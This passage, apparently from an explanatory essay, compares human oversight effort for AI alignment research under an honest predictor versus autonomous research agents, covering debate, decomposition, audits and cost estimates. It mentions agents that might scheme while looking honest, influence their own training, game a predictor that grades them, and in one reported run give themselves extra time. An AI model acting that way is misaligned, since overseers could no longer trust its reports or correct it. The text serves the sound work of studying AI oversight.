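The shared assumption hardly matters when there are few papers, but it accounts for almost all the risk when there are many. After ten passes, more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, which can't fall below about 4.1% while the assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the team can reduce that chance to 5% by testing the assumption directly, the risk drops to about 2.1%.

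Using papers that rely on different assumptions reduces the risk more than adding papers that rely on the same one. If five of the papers relied on one assumption and five on another, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, ten passes would leave a risk of about 0.7%.

To apply this to a real assessment, a checker can list the assumptions that several papers share, estimate how likely each one is to be wrong, and recalculate the risk. The arithmetic takes minutes, but finding the assumptions is much harder, and the estimates are judgements that nobody can score. According to Bowkis and colleagues, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them look related. The links can also change suddenly. For example, if the next agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out will fail at once.

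Two methods might make conceptual claims easier to check. One is to use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how claims depend on each other, with probabilities attached, as engineers sometimes do when they write safety cases. The other is to have an agent select a few key papers for people to combine, but then people have to trust the agent's selection.

### Splitting the claim into smaller ones

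Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. One such method is decomposition, in which people or AIs divide a hard claim into easier ones, judge each, and combine the results. The five-step outline of the honesty argument is a simple example of decomposition.

Splitting works well if the hard part turns out to contain questions that people can test. Step 5 might become three claims:

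- The model would be as honest if it believed nobody could find out.
- It would hold the same belief in the untested position as in the experiments.
- Nothing else about that position would change its behaviour.

The team can run experiments on the first claim and gather some evidence on the second. The third is still an open-ended judgement. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be common in alignment research, with experts still disagreeing about some of the smaller claims. They think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether the parts are easier remains an open question. Carlsmith also doubts that splitting always works. He doesn't expect a large team of ordinary online workers to succeed in evaluating a new piece of string theory, however finely someone divides the task.

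Combining the parts is also difficult, because even correct probabilities for each claim don't determine the probability that all of them are true. Suppose an argument needs all ten of its claims to be true, and each has a probability of 95%. The probability that all ten are true is about 60% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how they are related.

A reader also can't tell from a list what is missing from it. If nobody thinks of the possibility that the models were honest only because they might get caught, the list won't include it.

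### Debate between AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Each AI has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge may not have to read the whole report. Ideally, the debaters narrow their disagreement to one point that the whole argument depends on, and the judge decides only that point. Debate might also expose omissions, because the opposing AI gains by raising any explanation the report left out.

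Researchers have tested debate mostly on reading comprehension. The debaters can read a long story that the judge can't, so they stand in for experts and the judge stands in for someone who can't check the work directly. The judge has to choose between two answers.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without help, while AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

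These are large gains, but in both experiments the answer was in the story, and debaters could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine. Debaters arguing about step 5 of the honesty argument would have nothing to quote. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weaker AIs as judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

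Debate also has a known theoretical weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can offer an argument with 200 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. The judge then sees one AI with a detailed argument and another that can't point to any error in it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a solution in which one AI, the prover, splits the main claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under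 certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

One of those conditions is that the conclusion mustn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities of the parts. Safety assessments may not meet it. If a release is acceptable when step 5 has a probability of 0.90 but unacceptable when it has 0.88, the debate may not settle whether the release is acceptable. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, and people would still have to judge the claims at which the debate ends.

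Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate and worked on the 2025 paper, also worked on the 2026 argument about hidden errors. In that argument, Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine probabilities that depend on each other. A debate about any one of the ten papers could reach the right verdict on it and still leave the team with a risk estimate of 0.04% instead of 4%. A good debater might raise the shared assumption, but only if the debate covers the whole assessment.

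For the honesty report, a debate would probably help most if it ended on a question the team could test. One AI might argue that the tests are good evidence, and the other that the new model can recognise them. The team could then test whether it can. If the debate ended instead on how much a model's behaviour when observed reveals about its behaviour when unobserved, the judge would have little to go on except which AI argued better.

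### Trials on completed research

Before relying on any of these aids, a team can try them on research whose answer is known. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues propose this. The basic trial has four steps:

1. Choose finished research that the AI hasn't seen, such as results published after its training data ends.
2. Give the question to people who couldn't judge the answer by themselves.
3. Let half of them use the aid, for example a debate between AIs, and let the others work without it.
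4. Compare how often each group reaches the known result.

Carlsmith suggests having physicists from other fields judge recent string theory. For conceptual work, he suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether an aid helps those people catch them. He also suggests building simulated societies, so that researchers can ask what will happen in one and then run it to find out.

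Bowkis and colleagues also propose a trial in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. This would show which kinds of error get past reviewers. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast sets of related events, which would measure the skill needed for the ten papers.

A trial needs a fair number of questions. Suppose people judge correctly half the time without the aid and 70% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 93 judgements in each group. At four hours each, those 186 judgements would take roughly 740 hours, plus the time needed to find the questions and make sure the AI hasn't seen the answers.

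Neither proposal includes results. The closest thing to such a trial is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but it tested the agents rather than an aid for reviewers, and its reviewers were already experts.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose a way to reduce how much people have to read. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and a second agent would use only those to predict the conclusions of the originals. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed version. People could then study a handful of papers closely. But if all the originals shared a wrong assumption, even a perfect condensed version would contain it.

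Trials on completed research can only use questions that someone has answered or on which experts agree. An aid that helps physicists reach an established result in string theory might not help anyone judge step 5, which has no established result. Carlsmith acknowledges that these trials are harder to run in fields like philosophy, and suggests using narrower questions on which philosophers agree, such as whether an objection is strong. For the honesty team, a comparable question would be whether specialists recognise the possibility of getting caught as a serious objection to step 5. A good aid should help a non-specialist reviewer notice that objection, though the reviewer would still have to decide how much it matters.

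## Adding up the human effort under each plan

To compare the two plans, the honesty team can add up the hours people would have to work before relying on the result:

oversight burden = S + n × c + u × j + W.

People spend S hours setting up the checks. They then spend c hours checking each of n outputs, and j hours on each of u judgements that no check can settle. They also spend W hours on research that the AI leaves undone.

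### One project under both plans

Suppose the team wants a training method that makes its model more honest, and then a safety assessment of whether the model would stay honest in the untested position.

Under the predictor plan, people think of ten methods and the predictor forecasts how well each would work. People then implement the five with the best forecasts, run the experiments and write the assessment. Under the agent plan, agents invent and run about 150 methods, roughly the number Chen and colleagues report for one fault. People check the ten reports that matter most and write the assessment.

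| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building and validating honesty tests | 120 hours in both plans | Assumed |
| Scored record for the predictor | 300 questions × 45 minutes | Assumed |
| Hiding test data from the agents and setting up AI monitors | 80 hours | Assumed |
| Reading forecasts | 600 × 1 minute | Assumed |
| Checking agents' reports | 10 × 25 hours | Assumed |
| Unsettled judgements | 5 × 16 hours in both plans | Assumed |
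| Thinking of methods | 10 × 8 hours | Time limit from a study; number assumed |
| Implementing methods | 5 × 24 hours | Assumed |
| Writing the safety assessment | 150 hours in both plans | Scientists' estimates for a similar task in another field |

Only two of these figures rest on published numbers, and neither was measured on this project. The eight hours is the most time Chen and colleagues gave a researcher to develop an idea. The 150 hours comes from *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), in which climate scientists who had used an AI assistant estimated that a comparable assessment without AI would have taken from 100 to more than 200 hours.

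The agent plan includes no time for people to think of methods, and there is some evidence for leaving it out. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. In the five runs described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the person only set an access key and opened a terminal, and the agents had a first draft after 6.5 to 11.7 hours of work. But the records of those runs contained errors. In three of the runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and gave itself up to 260 extra seconds.

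With these inputs, the totals are:

| Hours of human work | Predictor | Research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up checks (S) | 345 | 200 |
| Checking outputs (n × c) | 10 | 250 |
| Unsettled judgements (u × j) | 80 | 80 |
| Research left to people (W) | 350 | 150 |
| Total | 785 | 680 |

The agent plan takes 105 fewer hours, but the gap is too small to mean much when most of the inputs are guesses. The totals also leave out the time to check people's own experiments, which someone should do because people make mistakes too. At 12 hours each, checking the five experiments in the predictor plan would add 60 hours. The agent plan also produces more research, because the agents try 150 methods, while people try five in the predictor plan.

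### Inputs that reverse the ranking

Changing a single assumption can make the predictor plan cheaper.

| Change | Predictor | Research agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 785 | 680 |
| People check 15 reports instead of 10 | 785 | 805 |
| People also replicate all 10 reports, at 48 hours each | 785 | 1,160 |
| Judging a question from a written argument takes 40 hours instead of 16 | 785 | 800 |
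| Implementing a method takes 2 hours instead of 24 | 675 | 680 |
| Five projects share the predictor's record and the agents' monitors | 605 | 616 |

Faster implementation would probably come from AI coding tools, and someone would have to check the code. If checking took ten hours for each of the five methods, it would add 50 hours to the 675, and using the agents would again take less human effort.

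Some inputs can't change the ranking because they are the same in both plans. For example, doubling the number of unsettled judgements adds 80 hours to each.

Having agents write the assessment would make a large difference to the hours people spend. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* cites a median of 1,139 hours for systematic meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. If people needed that long to write the assessment but could check an agent's version in 100 hours, the agent plan would take 630 hours and the predictor plan 1,774. But checking an assessment is one of the hardest tasks to do well, so people might spend 100 hours and approve it without having checked it properly.

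The number of hours per check, c, is the least reliable input. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that nobody can infer it from the length of the output, because it depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, how expert the checker is, and what happens if the claim is wrong. Most of these factors make a safety assessment slow to check, because its claims are new, its evidence is indirect, and a mistake could be disastrous.

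The number of outputs, n, can grow very quickly. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University told groups of ordinary AI agents to make progress in several scientific fields, without giving them any ideas. In a few weeks, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month, the agents produced enough material for 45 papers and eight laboratory programmes. Gusev and Bernal Neira also had to assume a checking time, and they think the three working days they allowed per item is probably too low. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days to check all 53 items.

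If n is everything the agents produce, n × c is more work than a team can do. The team has to choose what to read, as the honesty team did when it picked ten reports out of 150. For the other 140, it relied on AI monitors and automatic scores.

### Checking the source and checking each item

The two plans differ most in how much one hour of checking covers. The honesty team scores 300 forecasts once and can then use the record to judge the next 10,000, provided that the questions are similar and the predictor hasn't changed. The team has to check every report from the agents, no matter how many it has already checked.

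Checking reports provides some evidence about the agents. But if the ten reports were a random sample and all were sound, up to about 26% of the agents' other reports could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

The team could check more systematically how reliable the agents are as a source. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts examine a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field would accept a given kind of result on AI review alone only while the audits showed that AI reviewers judged it at least as well as people.

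Such an audit takes more human time than a forecasting record. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of reports are faulty, the team needs to find about 60 sound reports in a row. At 25 hours each, checking them takes 1,500 hours, compared with 225 hours for the 300 scored questions. The comparison is rough because the audit estimates how often the agents are wrong, while the scored questions measure how well the predictor's probabilities match events.

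The audit's result also depends on how many faulty reports the auditors notice. If 20% of reports are faulty and experts notice 30% of the faulty ones, the audit will find faults in only 6% of all reports. Forecasts of test results don't have this problem, because a script can count the false answers.

AI reviewers can't easily replace the experts. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research with little human help, found that one AI often judges another's work. Only one of the nine most autonomous systems it covered checked its results against anything outside the AI when repeating its research cycle.

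Checking the predictor's record takes little time partly because the predictor does less. Bengio compares the predictor to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data and doesn't plan experiments, although he says people could use it for planning later. People therefore have to do the rest of the research. In the worked example, they spend 10 hours checking forecasts and 350 hours doing research under the predictor plan, compared with 250 hours checking reports and 150 hours doing research under the agent plan.

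An hour of research may be worth more to the team than an hour of checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when a result took months to produce, people had to understand it to produce it, whereas they can now approve far more than they have read. Members of the honesty team who ran the five experiments themselves would know which results were fragile, but human research is slow.

### Conceptual questions by themselves

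Tests and reruns are enough to check much of the project. The release also depends on how much the honesty tests show about the untested position, and no check settles that.

If the predictor returns just the number 0.93, a checker can inspect only its track record and the consistency of its related answers. A checker who doubts the 0.93 has to build an argument from scratch, and so spends the 16 hours doing conceptual research. An explanation alongside the number would help.

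The agents' written argument gives the checker more to work with, but agents may also write convincing arguments for false conclusions.

Suppose the checker thinks a conclusion is 50% likely before reading anything. The agents can write a convincing argument for 90% of true conclusions and 60% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing argument raises the probability to 60%. If the agents become persuasive enough to argue convincingly for 85% of false conclusions, a convincing argument raises the probability to only 51%.

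A written argument is more valuable if someone checks its steps. If the checker finds the flaw in half of the convincing arguments for false conclusions and never rejects a sound argument, a conclusion whose argument survives has a 75% probability of being true in the first case and 68% in the second. Most of the benefit of a written argument comes from the checker's ability to find flaws, which is weakest on conceptual questions.

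People can also give too much weight to whatever they see first. In the survey that followed the climate assessment, 31% of the scientists agreed that the AI's proposals had anchored them in this way, 23% disagreed and the rest were neutral. A single number or a forty-page report could have the same effect on a checker.

On a conceptual question, the predictor gives people less to check but doesn't reduce how much they have to judge. It may increase it, because people have to think of the considerations that a written argument would have listed.

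The agent plan also involves probabilities that can't be scored. Its final product, the overall safety assessment, is a probability that Bowkis and colleagues want to be calibrated. Telling whether an estimate of 90% is accurate or the true rate is 80% requires 69 outcomes, which would take almost 35 years to collect at two new agents a year. The outcomes would also be doubtful, because an agent that schemed successfully would look honest.

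Both plans therefore end with a probability that nobody can score. The team can see how well the same system has forecast other things under the predictor plan, and how the agents or the people reached the number under the agent plan, but neither shows that the number is right.

Bowkis and colleagues say people are also bad at judging which research directions deserve resources and whether the research covers enough ground. A team with a predictor makes these judgments itself and may make them badly. When agents make them, the team has to notice what the agents never looked into.

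### Three views of which burden is lighter

LawZero expects to make the predictor trustworthy through training. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers are "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", which means that the effects an answer would have don't influence it. Bengio doesn't estimate hours of oversight. But if he is right that people can trust the system's confident answers, they would no longer have to check each one for deception, which could save a lot of work.

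The team, or someone it trusts, would have to check the training instead. They would need to confirm that no one had curated the data to steer the predictor or selected a version of it for the effects of its answers, and that the data did not present claims as facts. A person could show that fewer than one record in 1,000 is misfiled by reading 3,000 random records and finding no errors, which takes 50 hours at a minute each. That sample would easily miss a few hundred records planted among billions. If the system declined to answer two of the five conceptual questions, people would also have to judge those without its help.

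Carlsmith thinks people can check testable alignment research well enough to begin automating it. He argues that alignment researchers are in some ways better placed than biologists, because they can run experiments quickly and can read and change everything inside the system they study. People would also be reviewing an AI about as good as top human experts, which is more like reviewing a colleague's work than a superintelligence's. He compares a safety case to the work of rocket engineers, who rely on designs in untested conditions because they understand the underlying behaviour well, and he doesn't regard it as a special kind of philosophy. He accepts that checking many experiments adds to the total human effort, but expects the results to make each unsettled judgement easier. His argument depends on the agents not scheming.

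*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* offers some support, arguing that people can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, or whether it will lead to further work, as easily as in other fields. It says only the last step is unusually hard, which is judging whether the paper's assumptions hold and the work really makes AI safer. This is a good reason to expect companies to learn how to train research agents, because they face similar problems in other fields. It is less reassuring for a team about to release a model, because their decision depends on that last step.

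The third view is that both plans face the same unsolved problem. This is an inference from Bowkis and colleagues, who don't discuss a predictor like LawZero's. They write that forecasting and safety assessment both require combining judgements whose errors are related. They also consider training an agent to predict the results of honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to judge honesty itself, and conclude that this is no better than the tests. Both points seem to apply to a predictor. If ten papers share a doubtful assumption, a predictor asked for one overall probability has to allow for it, as a person or an agent would.

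LawZero replies that its predictor aims at the posterior over all the statements together, so it should take into account that the ten papers could fail at once. That is correct for the exact posterior, but a trained predictor only approximates it, and the team can't measure the error on this question. The team could at least score the predictor on sets of related questions whose answers are already known, such as whether ten tests that share a method all failed on the same new model.

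These views partly concern different parts of the total human effort. LawZero argues that each answer needs less checking, and Carlsmith argues that checking experiments is worthwhile. The inference from Bowkis and colleagues concerns unsettled judgements, where neither plan has an established advantage.

### Using a predictor to check an agent

The team could combine the plans by using a predictor to grade the claims in an agent's report. Someone would split the report into separate claims, and the predictor would give each a probability. People would then read the claims with low probabilities and a random sample of the others. The report should reach the predictor in the form "this agent claimed X", because the predictor might otherwise treat the agent's conclusions as established facts.

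The predictor needs a new track record under this arrangement, because one that forecasts test scores well may be poor at spotting false claims in papers. The team could score it on claims that people have already rerun or replicated. Collecting these takes a lot of work, but planting errors in sound reports takes less and also produces claims known to be false.

The team would also have to check that the agents hadn't learned to get high grades from the predictor for flawed work. Like training on human approval, training agents on the predictor's grades, or keeping only the agents that get high ones, would leave the errors that the grader misses. Bengio acknowledges that agents might exploit weaknesses in a predictor that screens their actions, and the 2026 paper's argument doesn't cover deliberately misleading questions. One test is to compare the predictor's accuracy on reports from agents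 trained on its grades with its accuracy on reports from agents that weren't.

A more modest use is to have the predictor pick the steps that people should read. To avoid burying fatal faults among minor ones, as the AI reviewers did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it could rank steps by

chance that the step is wrong × fall in the conclusion's probability if it is.

Suppose the honesty report's conclusion has a probability of 0.93. If a coding step has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would lower that probability to 0.60, the step scores about 0.02, which is the chance of an error times the drop it would cause. The step from tested to untested behaviour might have a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error there might lower the probability to 0.30, so it scores about 0.13. People should read that step first.

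If this reduced the time per report from 25 hours to 10, it would save 150 hours on ten reports. The predictor's record takes 225 hours to build, so the arrangement would start to save time overall with the second project.

This plan adds a check for flawed steps that the predictor fails to flag. Suppose a report has 200 steps, ten of them flawed, and the predictor flags 20 steps, including eight of the flawed ones. If people read 30 of the other 180 at random, they have a 31% chance of seeing at least one of the two flawed steps it missed. Planting errors would again give a better estimate of how often the predictor misses flaws. But the predictor can rank only the steps in the report, so it won't flag an explanation that the agent never considered. Nobody can score the numbers used to rank conceptual steps, so people should read those steps whatever their rank.

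A predictor could also save the agents work. Chen and colleagues suggest training forecasters to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, so that slow and expensive experiments go to the most promising ideas. To check the forecaster, the team would occasionally test a random sample of the ideas it rejected. Otherwise, the team would see results only for ideas the forecaster rated highly, and wouldn't notice if it consistently underrated one kind of method.

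They also propose a forecaster of rare or new kinds of misbehaviour. It would learn by predicting each model generation's faults from what people knew about the previous one. It could help the team decide which tests to build, a task the agents can't do well when no benchmark exists. Its record would be short, though, because there have been few generations and developers may not have recorded faults that seemed minor at the time.

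Finally, the predictor could give its own probability for the statement in the agents' overall assessment. If the agents put the chance of scheming at 4% and the predictor puts it at 20%, the team can use conditional questions to look for the assumption behind the difference. If both put it at 4%, the team has to find out whether the predictor is only repeating the agents. The team can test this by asking again without the agents' reports in the context. If the answer changes to 20%, the agreement came from the reports, and both 4% estimates depend on any assumption the reports share.
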